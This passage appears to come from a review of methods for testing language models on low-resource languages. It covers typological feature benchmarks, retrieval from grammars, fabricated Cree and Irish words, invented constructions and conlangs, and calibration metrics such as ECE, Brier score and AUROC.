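Neighbouring languages can also share features through contact, so a tester could add a third baseline from the geographically nearest recorded languages. A model that beats all three baselines must have some other source of information about the language.

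### The same questions with and without a source

Grambank suits open-book tests because most of its values come with a reference to a page in a grammar. *言語記述・比較研究のための LLMベンチマークの自動生成* (Murawaki [村脇], 2026), a Japanese paper on building benchmarks automatically, used these references to write 200 pairs of questions about 100 features in 38 languages. Both questions in a pair gave the language and Grambank's definition of the feature. The open-book version added an extract from the source and told the model to use only that extract as evidence.

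| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.5% | 63.0% |

The extracts raised both models' scores by about 11 points. However, 127 of the 200 correct answers are 0, the code that usually means a feature is absent, so a model that always answered 0 would score 63.5%. Without the extracts, both models scored well below that. With them, GPT-5 mini got four more questions right than a model that always answered 0, and Qwen3-30B got one fewer.

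These open-book scores probably understate how well the models can read. Grambank cites printed page numbers, which often differ from PDF page numbers. Murawaki matched the two for 128 questions, but for the other 72 the program treated the cited number as a PDF page number, so some extracts may have come from the wrong pages.

The treatment of uncertainty also lowered the models' scores. Murawaki left out every item that Grambank codes "?", a code that makes up 18% of all Grambank entries, because in a closed-book test it is hard to separate a model's lack of knowledge from a gap in the data. But the definitions in the prompt still listed "?" as a possible answer, so a model that used it to express uncertainty always got the question wrong.

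### Finding the right paragraph

A grammar may run to hundreds of pages, and in practice nobody selects the relevant ones for the model. One solution is retrieval, in which a search program selects passages that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. Kornilov and Shavrina (2024), in *From MTEB to MTOB*, tested this with GPT-4o on 148 grammars from around the world.

They first checked how good the search results were. For 14 grammars, they took the 50 paragraphs that a standard keyword search ranked highest for the order of subject, object and verb, and labelled all 700 by hand. About 39% were unrelated to the order of any elements. Another 42% mentioned order without giving the answer, for example by describing the order of something else. Only about 13% gave enough information for a linguist to determine the order, so a model that relies on these results has to ignore a lot of text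 that looks relevant.

Kornilov and Shavrina then asked GPT-4o about several features, with and without retrieved paragraphs. They tried four versions of the open-book test, which differed in the search method and in whether the prompt included the database's coding instructions. The table gives the best of the four.

| Feature | From memory | Best result with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Order of subject, object and verb | 55.5% | 73.0% |
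| Negation marked on the verb | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Number of grammatical cases | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| Yes-no questions marked by intonation alone | 45.0% | 89.9% |
| Yes-no questions marked by a change of word order | 96.5% | 99.3% |

Choosing the best of four versions exaggerates the gains a little, and the researchers ran each version only once. The scores also cover slightly different sets of languages, because only the open-book scores include languages whose grammars did not contain the answer. Still, the 45-point rise for intonation is far too large for these problems to explain.

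The number of grammatical cases remained the hardest question. The evidence may be spread across chapters, because WALS counts some markers as case even when a grammar describes them under syntax rather than with nouns. The last row of the table shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Few languages change their word order to ask a question, so GPT-4o could reach 96.5% from memory while recognising few of those that do. With retrieval, its accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, but its macro F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.94.

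### An agent that reads whole grammars

AutoTypologist, the system Yang and colleagues built to code Grambank features, is an agent, meaning it chooses its own steps. It reads section summaries to plan where to look, then reads the chosen sections in full. It then has up to ten rounds in which it can search for a passage, follow a cross-reference or count how often a grammatical label occurs. It keeps a list of claims for and against each answer, with their sources. Once it reaches an answer, the same model gets a new prompt to try to disprove it.

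Yang and colleagues tested five models on 25 languages from 14 families under four conditions: from memory, with glossed and translated examples, with the text of the grammar, and with both the text and the examples. The table gives weighted F1, which weights each value by how common it is, with macro F1 in brackets.

| Model | Glossed examples only | Grammar text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7 (34.0) | 55.9 (41.3) |
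| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.4 (38.1) | 60.1 (47.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.8 (45.4) | 70.7 (59.2) |
| Gemma4-31B | 64.5 (50.5) | 69.6 (54.6) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.5 (42.8) | 69.1 (56.4) |

The majority-class baseline has a weighted F1 of 62.5. All five models did worse from memory than with glossed examples, so at least three of them fell below the baseline when working from memory. The two smallest models stayed below it even when given the text of the grammar.

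Every model did better with the text than with the examples, which suggests that they can follow a linguist's explanation more easily than they can work out a rule from data. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B conflict: the difference is 6.9 points in the main results but −0.8 in the paper's significance test. Its scores for individual languages fit the larger figure. Giving a model both text and examples did not significantly help any of the five, and lowered the scores of the two smallest by 5.4 and 7.7 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra material may have included irrelevant evidence or made the evidence harder to weigh.

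A score of about 70 may be closer to the practical limit than it looks, because the databases sometimes disagree. Kornilov and Shavrina cite a comparison by Baylor and colleagues in which WALS and Grambank agreed 69% of the time on average across six features. Some of these disagreements are errors, and others may come from different definitions. Either way, a model could match one database perfectly and still score poorly on the other.

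### When the model and the coder read different books

For at least 11 of the 25 languages, the agent did not read the source that Grambank's coder used. For Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, the coder used a grammar sketch from a 2016 master's thesis, while the agent read the same linguist's full 2022 grammar. For Karbi, a language of north-east India, the coder used a 1978 description in German, while the agent read a 2021 grammar of Amri Karbi, which ISO lists as a separate language.

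A difference like this can make a correct answer count as an error. If the sketch of Kalamang did not settle a question, the coder would have entered "?". If the full grammar settles it, an agent that reads the grammar correctly will lose a mark. The results fit this explanation. When Qwen3.6-27B had the text of the grammar, its five lowest F1 scores for present features were on Kalamang, Moloko, Karbi, Chakali and Kagayanen, which are all among the 11. It did well on Mauwake, where the newer book is a later version of the same linguist's grammar.

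This matters most for "?". The F1 scores for individual languages show how well a model recognises an unsettled question better than the breakdown of wrong answers does. Averaged over the languages, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.81 for the value 0, 0.63 for the value 1 and only 0.15 for "?". In eight languages its F1 for "?" was zero. Part of this is a failure to answer "?" when the evidence is thin, and part may come from later grammars that settle the question. Checking the "?" items against the book that the agent read would separate the two.

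### How the agent goes wrong

Yang and colleagues checked 180 of the agent's errors against the grammars and found five types. They do not report how common each type was.

The agent failed to find the relevant passage in only one type. One Grambank question is whether Japhug speakers can form nouns from verbs to name the object of an action. The grammar describes these forms under "object participles". The agent instead searched the sections on noun formation and compounds, returned to the same section in its tenth and last round, and concluded with a confidence of 0.10 that Japhug had no such pattern. The final check rejected this conclusion, but it wrongly relied on the compounds to do so. A linguist would have known that object participles and nouns of this kind overlap.

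In the other types, the agent had relevant evidence and misjudged it. It sometimes put a form in the wrong grammatical category, as when it mistook the Papuan Malay adverbs for auxiliaries. In Chácobo, a language of Bolivia, it mistook a noun-phrase ending, which marks the doer of an action, for a verb marker. In Chakali, a language of Ghana, it treated a plural ending as a separate word, apparently because the label under it was "PL".

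Sometimes the agent applied stricter criteria than Grambank does. Ik, a language of Uganda, expresses past time through combinations of markers. Because none of them is devoted to past tense alone, the agent answered that Ik does not mark the past. A separate experiment tested general rules, including one that languages whose verbs show person or gender also mark tense or mood. The agent again decided that Ik had no proper tense system, treated it as a counterexample, and wrongly declared the rule false with a confidence of 0.95.

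The agent usually rejected the false versions of these rules. Working from grammars, it found support for them in an average of fewer than 0.1 languages out of ten. It found support for the real rules in an average of 5.5 languages with Gemma4-31B, 3.6 with Qwen3.6-27B and 1.3 with GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini was more cautious, and judged the evidence insufficient for about eight languages in ten whether the rule was real or false.

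### Testing reading without the search

*LingGym* gives the model the grammar passage that explains each example, so the model doesn't have to search for it. The benchmark contains 19,612 glossed sentences from the grammars of 18 languages. Each question hides one word and offers four choices, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model first sees only the sentence, and then the glosses, the grammar's explanation, and an English translation are added one at a time.

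| Information given | LLaMA 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 29.6% | 41.5% | 39.6% |
| With glosses | 30.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| With glosses and explanation | 39.4% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| With glosses, explanation and translation | 50.3% | 77.0% | 81.2% |

The explanation added about 17 points for DeepSeek-R1, so the model could apply a stated rule to a sentence in a language it otherwise handled poorly. It still missed a third of the questions when given the right passage. The translation added another 16 points, but some of that gain may have little to do with grammar, because the English sentence can reveal the meaning of the hidden word.

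*LingGym* treats the scores for the sentence alone, which are all above the 25% expected by chance, as a sign that the models had seen the languages in training. The answer options could also explain these scores. The researchers deliberately made two of the three wrong options similar to the right one, in form or meaning, so a model could beat chance by picking the option that most resembles the others. Showing models the options without the sentence would reveal how much this helps.

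Many of the remaining errors involved the abbreviations that linguists use in glosses. For example, one sentence in Komnzo, a language of New Guinea, meant "with the tools here". The right option had an ending labelled "INS", for instrumental, which expresses "with", but DeepSeek-R1 chose the same word without the ending. *LingGym* proposes explaining the abbreviations in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues later gave AutoTypologist the list of abbreviations from each grammar.

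### Telling the causes of an error apart

The gap between a model's closed-book and open-book scores does not by itself show why the model was wrong. GPT-5 mini answered 109 of Murawaki's questions correctly from memory and 131 with an extract. The extracts may have corrected 22 answers and made no right answers wrong, or corrected 50 and made 28 wrong. A tester should compare the answers to each question across conditions. The tester should also add two conditions, one with a passage chosen by a linguist and one with the same passage and its terms explained in the words of the question.

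| From memory | With a hand-picked passage | With the terms explained too | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model did not know the fact |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The grammar and the question use different terms |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model reads poorly, or the answer key is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Right or wrong | The first answer was a guess, or the passage misled the model |

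If the model succeeds with a hand-picked passage but fails when it has to search the book, the problem is in the search. The search may have failed because it used different terms from the grammar, as happened with Japhug. Repeating it with the grammar's own terms would show whether that is the cause.

The published results suggest that all of these causes contribute. Missing knowledge explains much of the closed-book failure, because scores rise in nearly every study when the models are given a description. But it cannot explain why GPT-5 mini still missed about a third of the questions with an extract, or DeepSeek-R1 a third of those in *LingGym* with the grammar's explanation. How to improve a model depends on the cause. More text about a language would help a model that lacks the facts, while a list of equivalent terms might be enough for one that searches the wrong chapter.

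An under-documented language may have no grammar book to put in the prompt. *Towards Corpus-Grounded Agentic LLMs for Multilingual Grammatical Analysis* (2025) offers a partial alternative, an agent that works out word order from sentences that linguists have already labelled for grammar. This can show how often each order occurs, whereas WALS gives only a single value. Most under-documented languages have no such labelled sentences either, so a tester would need help from speakers or a linguist who works with them.

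## Testing for invented words, constructions and grammars

In a multiple-choice test, a model can pick the wrong feature value but can't invent one, so fabrication shows up only when the model writes its own answer. In *Hire a Linguist!*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in both formats on Manchu, Gitksan and Arapaho. GPT-4 picked the right reply to a line of dialogue from four options 43% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. When it translated sentences from the same languages, it scored zero on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations could still be fluent English. Even after seeing three examples, GPT-4 turned a Manchu question about how many students were Chinese and how many Korean into a statement that soldiers and common people must have courage.

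### Splitting an answer into claims

Free text has no set of options to mark it against. A tester can instead break the answer into single claims, look up each one in a grammar or dictionary, and mark it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Suppose a model writes this about Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of western Canada:

> *Amisk* means "beaver" and *êkwa* means "thing". *Mîcisow* means "he or she has a meal", so "I have a meal" is *nimîcisow*. The adjective *miyo* means "good". Older speakers often drop the last sound of *mîcisow* in fast speech.

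The passage is made up for illustration. Arppe (2024), in *AI*, gives the correct forms while reviewing sample pages from a vocabulary book that is probably machine-written.

| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| *Amisk* means "beaver" | Arppe gives this meaning | Supported |
| *Êkwa* means "thing" | It means "and"; "thing" is *kîkway* | Contradicted |
| *Mîcisow* means "he or she has a meal" | Arppe gives this meaning | Supported |
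| "I have a meal" is *nimîcisow* | The correct form is *nimîcison* | Contradicted |
| *Miyo* means "good" | Arppe gives "good, well" | Supported |
| *Miyo* is an adjective | It is a preverb, an element that goes before a verb stem | Contradicted |
| Older speakers drop the last sound of *mîcisow* | The corrections do not cover fast speech | Unverifiable |

The sentence about *miyo* contains two claims, because calling the word an adjective is itself a claim about Cree grammar. A scorer who marked whole sentences would have to call it entirely right or wrong. Scorers can also split the same text differently. For example, "*Êkwa* is a noun meaning 'thing'" could count as one error or two, so testers need a written rule for splitting text into claims before they compare models.

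Real answers also contain near misses. Of the first eight verbs in the book, Arppe judged five entirely wrong and one largely right. The other two were close. The book translates a form of "run" as "come", and it lists *nitawi*, a preverb for "go", as a verb. It helps to check separately whether a form exists and whether it has the stated meaning. *Amisk*, which the book translates as "time", is a real word with a different meaning. *Kiteyimiht*, supposedly "know", may be a garbled version of *kiskêyihtam*, "he or she knows it".

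A real word can also be missing from a dictionary. Zhang and colleagues could not find the stem of the Gitksan word *mismaaxwsxum*, a plural form meaning "white", so they used the closest entry, *maaxwsxw*. Their Manchu dictionary used *q*, *x* and *v* where their texts used *c*, *š* and *ū*. A program that accepted only exact matches would mark such words as fabrications, but one that accepted close matches might also accept *kiteyimiht*.

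### Why unverifiable claims are not false

Suppose a model writes 100 claims about each of two languages, and 80 are true in both cases. The published grammar of the first language covers 90 of the claims, and that of the second covers only 40. If true claims are equally common inside and outside the grammars, the marks come out like this:

| | Well-described language | Under-documented language |
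|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 32 |
| Contradicted | 18 | 8 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 60 |
| Score if unverifiable counts as false | 72% | 32% |
| Score on the claims that the grammar covers | 80% | 80% |
| Possible share of true claims | 72–82% | 32–92% |

The model is equally accurate about both languages. Counting unverifiable claims as false would make it look less than half as accurate about the second, when the only difference is that linguists have written less about that language.

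Leaving out the unverifiable claims is fairer, but it assumes that they are true as often as the others. A model may well fabricate more on topics that no grammar covers. A speaker or linguist could check a random 30 of the 60 unverifiable claims. If 15 of them were true, the best estimate would be 32 + 30, or 62 true claims in 100.

A form's absence from a source can show that it is wrong if the source lists every form of that kind. A grammar that prints the full set of verb endings contradicts any ending outside that set, but a word's absence from a pilot dictionary of 1,000 words proves very little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 75% of the world's languages have a dictionary and 60% have a grammar. The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024), an essay by the linguist Ross Perlin, describes Seke, a language of northern Nepal that has neither a dictionary nor an agreed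 spelling. Nearly everything a model wrote about Seke vocabulary would be unverifiable without the help of its roughly 700 speakers.

Repeating a question can expose some inventions without a reference book. Arppe asked ChatGPT for common Cree verbs and later for common adjectives. ChatGPT gave *mīcisow* as "to eat" among the verbs and as "good" among the adjectives, and *kīhkīw* as both "to sing" and "big". Contradictions like these show that at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of accuracy. GPT-3 translated its own wrong words back to the original meaning, and ChatGPT gave *nōhkom*, which means "my grandmother", as "to speak" in two separate lists.

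### Errors and coinages in Irish

A dictionary can show that *nimîcisow* is wrong because Cree already has a form for "I have a meal". It is less clear whether a word is wrong when a model invents it for something that has no established name. *Synthetic Fluency* reports 21 invented Irish words from one model and 52 from another, evidently GPT-4o and its smaller Mini version respectively.

Both models often applied real Irish rules to the wrong words. For "we sequenced", GPT-4o conjugated *sraith*, a noun meaning "series", as a verb. The result, *shraitheamar*, has the correct past-tense ending and initial consonant change. For "windmill", Mini joined *gaoth* ("wind") to *moill*, which resembles the English "mill" but means "delay". This produced *gaothmhoill*, a well-formed compound that means "wind delay". Other inventions clearly broke the rules, such as Mini's *Aknowimid* for "you know",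 which contains letters that are not in the traditional Irish alphabet.

These counts don't show how often the models invent words in ordinary use. General news texts had produced no inventions in a pilot test, so the researchers chose two technology articles and a talk on synthetic biology. They told the models to translate everything except names and to add no comments. If a word stayed in English, they asked for a new translation that included it. A model that had no Irish word for something therefore couldn't leave a gap or say that it was guessing. But the totals appear to count each different word once, although Mini used *gaothchumhachta*, its invention for "wind turbine", nine times, so readers of the translations would meet invented words more often than the totals indicate.

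The paper uses the label "good confabulation" only for a well-formed invention where Irish has no official term. It found three, all from GPT-4o, including *micririaltóir* for "microcontroller" and *Seanríochtaí*, literally "old kingdoms", for the single-celled organisms called Archaea. It judges words like *tripléid* for "triplets" more harshly, because Irish already has *tríríní*. But Irish speakers also replace existing words. A 1959 dictionary translates "zoo" as *gairdín ainmhithe*, "garden of animals", and a 1977 one has *zú*. The researchers therefore leave open whether the inventions harm the language.

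A tester can judge an invented word by how the model presents it, without predicting whether Irish speakers will adopt it. A model that writes "There is no established term, but you could say *micririaltóir*" is offering a coinage, whereas one that gives *micririaltóir* as the Irish for "microcontroller" is stating something false, even if speakers take up the word ten years later. *Synthetic Fluency* cannot distinguish these cases because its prompts banned comments.

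Invented words also vary in quality, and even one of the best contains a mistake. It uses *rialtóir*, which means a person who controls something, whereas the device would be a *rialtán*. Testers should record when they checked each word, because Irish terminologists constantly update their national database.

### Constructions that human judges do not recognise

Models can invent grammatical patterns as well as words. In linguistics, a "construction" is a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning, such as the unusual word order in "a terrible five weeks". In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for constructions that a model distinguishes but people do not.

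They collected 100 English sentences for each of five clause types, such as the passive. They then made up names like "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 one of these names with an example sentence, and asked it to pick the three matching sentences out of six. All the sentences in a prompt belonged to the same clause type, so there was no right choice, but GPT-4 nearly always made a choice anyway. In one of the few cases where it found no match, it gave the partly nonsensical explanation that none of the sentences had a certain kind of pronoun referring to "a salient set from the discourse".

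GPT-4 also seemed to sort the sentences consistently. For every name and clause type, it treated pairs of sentences the same way in 90% to 95% of cases. Dunn and Eida divided the sentences into two groups on this basis but could find no grammatical difference between them. For example, one group included "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters", while the other included a sentence about change being "driven by the wish of women".

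A linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction could have run the same test and would have taken the stable sorting as confirmation that the model had learned the construction. The procedure could not have shown that the construction did not exist, because earlier studies of this kind tested only constructions that linguists already accepted.

The figure of 90% to 95% should be compared with chance, but Dunn and Eida do not report a chance level. For each name and clause type, they ran 100 prompts, each with six sentences drawn from a set of 100. About six in seven of the sentence pairs that appeared together did so only once, and a pair that appears once can't be sorted inconsistently. If the score included such pairs, random sorting would also have scored very high.

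Their second experiment has a similar weakness. They took the internal representations of sentences in a small model, Pythia 1.4B, and used a clustering program to split each clause type into two groups. A simple classifier then scored 0.93 to 0.99 at telling the groups apart, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 on the real clause types. But the program had formed the groups from the same representations the classifier used, so a high score was likely whatever the model had learned. Both experiments are better evidence that the method can confirm a false hypothesis than that the models have learned something false about English grammar.

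Decoys would fix much of this. To find out whether a model has learned a construction, a linguist can test several invented ones in the same way and count the result only if the real one scores clearly higher. The prompt should also allow the answer "none". These checks matter more for small languages than for English, where Dunn and Eida could judge the sentences themselves. A linguist studying a language with a few elderly speakers may have nobody to ask whether a new pattern the model reports is real.

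### A generated grammar of Moklen

Spencer and Kongborrirak had GPT-4o mini write a grammar for Moklen, which has fewer than 1,000 speakers, most of them over 50. They had a dictionary of about 1,000 words and a small set of sentences with English translations. A program first cut each Moklen sentence into words, always preferring the longest match in the dictionary. Otherwise it might have split *maklaw* ("to speak") into *ma* ("horse") and *klaw* ("speak"). The program then attached every dictionary meaning to each word and put the English meanings in Moklen order. From this material, the model wrote grammar rules in a formal notation that parsing software can use, followed by entries for 100 words that did not appear in the sentences.

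The researchers judged 86 of the 100 entries accurate. Some of the rest were incomplete. For example, the entry for *data* gave the meaning "on" but omitted "the top". Since the model could consult the dictionary, this result mostly shows that it can convert known facts into a new format. The rules are the harder test, and the paper gives an overall judgement of them instead of a count. The model correctly identified nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and covered most of the language's structures. But it also gave Moklen determiners (the class of words that includes "the"), which the language does not have in the English sense.

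In a translation test, translation into Moklen improved when the prompt included a reference grammar that Spencer and Kongborrirak had written, but the paper does not show that the model's own grammar would have helped. The researchers also judged the model's output, so an independent linguist might have assessed the reference or the output differently. They acknowledge that Moklen words do not change their endings, which may have made the task easier than it would be for most languages.

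They suggest that an error like the one with the determiners might occasionally point to a real pattern that linguists have overlooked. That is possible, and the idea would be worth checking with speakers. Asking the model to confirm it would repeat the mistake that Dunn and Eida describe.

### Whether models can write an unfamiliar grammar

The determiners raise the question of whether a model falls back on English patterns when it lacks information. Researchers can test this with a newly constructed language, because the model can't have been trained on a grammar of it.

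In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2026) had models apply the rules of nine designed grammars to 45 English sentences, one feature at a time. Eight of the grammars were loosely based on real languages. The ninth, called "hard", combined rare features, such as putting the object first and marking its role with a prefix. A combined error rate for word order and grammatical markers averaged 28 for the Welsh-like grammar and 85 for the hard one.

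Models can follow word orders that differ from English. Three models made no word-order mistakes in the Welsh-like and Arabic-like grammars, which put the verb first. Across all the results, rarer word orders were only weakly associated with more mistakes (a correlation of 0.29). The hard grammar also required far more prefixes than the Welsh-like one, so rarity alone may not explain its high error rate.

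Traces of English remained even in good answers. For "The children played in the park", Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly added the prefix meaning "in" to "park", but left the English word "in" after it. GPT-4o mini reversed the sentence to "park the in played children the" and added no markers. Starting from English sentences probably encouraged these errors, as Taguchi and Sproat acknowledge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given four worked examples and a summary of the grammar, its average error rate fell from 54 to 15.

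In *ConlangCrafter*, Alper, Yanuka and colleagues (2025) had models design languages and compared the results on 16 basic WALS features. Any two of 1,874 real languages differed on 43% of the features on average. When a model chose the features itself in response to a single prompt, its languages differed on only 25% to 35%, a narrow range of designs. The figure rose to between 56% and 60% when the researchers divided the work into stages and had a random number generator choose the features. The models could therefore describe unusual languages, but rarely did so without this help. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in stages accounted for most of the increase.

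The models had more trouble following their own rules. Another model, OpenAI's o3, checked whether ten translated sentences followed the grammar of each invented language. Only 54% of the best model's sentences did, even with the full method, which included rounds of self-correction. Two linguists who checked a sample were somewhat more lenient than o3 and agreed with each other only moderately. Even experts evidently have to use judgement when marking a sentence against a written grammar, which is a reason to have at least two people mark the claims in any free-text test.

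Both results bear on fabricated grammars of real languages. If a model fills gaps with common features, many of its guesses will be right by luck, and the sketch will look plausible to someone who knows related languages. As in the feature tests, claims about features that are unusual for the language's family are the most informative. Evaluators can also check a sketch for internal consistency, even if the language has no published grammar. For example, if a sketch describes the verb as coming last but includes an example with the verb in the middle, something in the sketch is wrong.

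### Invented material in books and on Wikipedia

APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN* describes one series of the suspect vocabulary books on Amazon, which covers Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot. Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, looked at a sample from *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives* and found that most of the words were mistranslated or made up. *Nikan*, which means "in the front", was translated as "all", and he did not recognise *kostaw*. The book's title is also doubtful because, according to Lewis, Cree does not fully have adjectives.

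Nobody has proved how the books were written. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as entirely machine-generated, but such tools are unreliable. Arppe, who first feared that someone had copied his laboratory's Cree dictionary, got more informative evidence by testing the free version of ChatGPT, which produced similar lists. When he asked for adjectives, he got ten, with no note that the category barely fits the language. When he asked for 1,000 nouns, he again got only ten, but this did not reassure him because other versions might have looser limits. He also found similar titles for Kannada, Sanskrit and Norn, an extinct language of Orkney and Shetland.

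Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who bought the Ojibwe verb book, says in Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* that the supposed author's name and community change with the language. She worries most about learners who study the book in good faith and become discouraged later. Amazon removed the Plains Cree adjective book and several other titles after APTN News contacted the company, but the Ojibwe series came back under new listings. In March 2026, CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* reported similar warnings about dictionaries and elders' teachings online.

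Small editions of Wikipedia have the same problem on a larger scale. Volunteers on four African-language editions have estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles are uncorrected machine translations. Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition in Greenlandic, an official language with about 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* explains that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades and that translation programs had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

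Perlin fears that models could come to define what counts as knowing a language like Seke, especially as the number of native speakers falls. No study has yet measured how much invented text from these books and articles has entered training data, but even a small amount could matter for a language with almost no other text online.

A scorer who searched the web for evidence that *nikan* means "all" might find the Plains Cree book and wrongly mark the claim as supported. A source should therefore count as support only if the tester can trace it to speakers or to a linguist who worked with them. Works published before chatbots became widely available are safer, though they can also contain mistakes. For recent books, the quickest check may be to ask a teacher of the language. Lewis had never heard of the supposed Cree expert named on the Plains Cree book's cover, and he says the people who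 teach and publish in Plains Cree usually know one another.

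## Testing whether confidence matches knowledge

A learner who asks a chatbot for a Cree verb can't check the answer, but would be misled less often if the model indicated when it was likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To test this, researchers need a confidence score for every answer, which they can get in several ways.

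### Where a confidence score comes from

A model writes text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the model's confidence. In free text, the probability also depends on the wording. A model with high confidence about Komi-Zyrian's family may split its probability between "Uralic" and "Finno-Ugric", and a correct word with an unfamiliar spelling may get a low probability. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

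Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four kinds of confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven widely spoken languages, and found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated. The models favoured multiples of five and sometimes stated less than 25% on questions with four options, where even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

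Another method is to ask the same question ten times and use the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. If eight of the ten answers are "Niger-Congo", the confidence is 80%. This method requires ten times as many queries and misses any error the model makes every time.

Models also express doubt in words like "probably", which a tester has to turn into numbers. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest probability that each of 80 hedged answers seemed to convey. In English, the lowest and highest values were 23 percentage points apart on average, so giving "probably" a single number makes it look more precise than it is. Interpretations also varied by language, with Japanese speakers giving the most confident expressions lower values than speakers of the other six languages did. When the questions had no answer options, hedges were slightly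 better calibrated than token probabilities, though both were off by about 50 points on average.

A model's internal activity may show uncertainty that its text doesn't express. Researchers train a small program, called a hallucination detector, to predict from this activity whether an answer is right. They need access to the activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Marked answers are hard to get for languages in which few people can check them.

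Testers can also measure how easily a model gives up a correct answer. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements about fictional or newly invented things before a question about a true statement. When the invented things were unfamiliar, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. A tester could check whether a model still classifies Komi-Zyrian as Uralic when statements about invented languages come before the question. However, a model that changes its answer may be suggestible rather than unsure.

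### Calibration, ranking and coverage

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

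Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about languages. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 40 of them are right. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence, and 50 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.50 and 0.10, and each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

In the Brier score, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the first hundred answers average 0.49. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36, so the second hundred average 0.26. The Brier score for all 200 is 0.375. A model that gave 50% confidence every time would score 0.25.

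A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in this example was right 90 times out of 200, so if it had given the same answers with 45% confidence each time, its calibration error would have been zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

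The risk-coverage curve shows how often a model would be wrong if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Risk should fall as coverage shrinks.

| | Example model | "45%" for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.375 | 0.248 |
| AUROC | 0.45 | 0.50 |
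| Risk at 100% coverage | 55% | 55% |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 60% | 55% on average |

The example model has a higher error rate on its confident answers than on the rest, so a learner who trusted only the confident ones would be worse off than one who ignored the model's confidence.

Real results can also show good calibration but poor ranking. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence in true and false statements by comparing the probability a model assigned to each statement under a prompt to expect a fact and under a prompt to expect a falsehood. The calibration error was 0.16 in English and only 0.06 in Hindi, but AUROC was 0.78 in English and 0.58 in Hindi. Judged by calibration error alone, the confidence scores would seem more useful in Hindi.

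### What an average over languages can hide

A test of facts about languages will usually have more questions about well-known languages, because the databases have more entries for them. In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence:

| Languages | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 3 to 5 | 900 | 765 | 85% | 0.05 |
| Class 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.50 |
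| All together | 1,000 | 795 | 79.5% | 0.005 |

The model is 50 percentage points overconfident about the languages with the least text, but the overall error is only half a point. The model is slightly underconfident about the other languages, and there are nine times as many of them, so the two errors nearly cancel out. Evaluators therefore need to calculate the error separately for each resource class.

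Published averages hide smaller gaps of this kind. In one set of results, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an average calibration error of 20.9% across all languages, with 16.7% for high-resource languages and 27.1% for low-resource ones. AUROC was 0.78 and 0.60 respectively. These questions were also asked in the languages themselves.

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to fit a rule that converts the model's confidence into a more accurate number. In the invented example, a single rule for all languages would barely change the 80% confidence, because that figure is nearly right overall. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) describes fitting a separate rule for each group, and multicalibration, which allows groups to overlap. Multicalibration would suit languages, because each belongs to a resource class, a family and a region at once.

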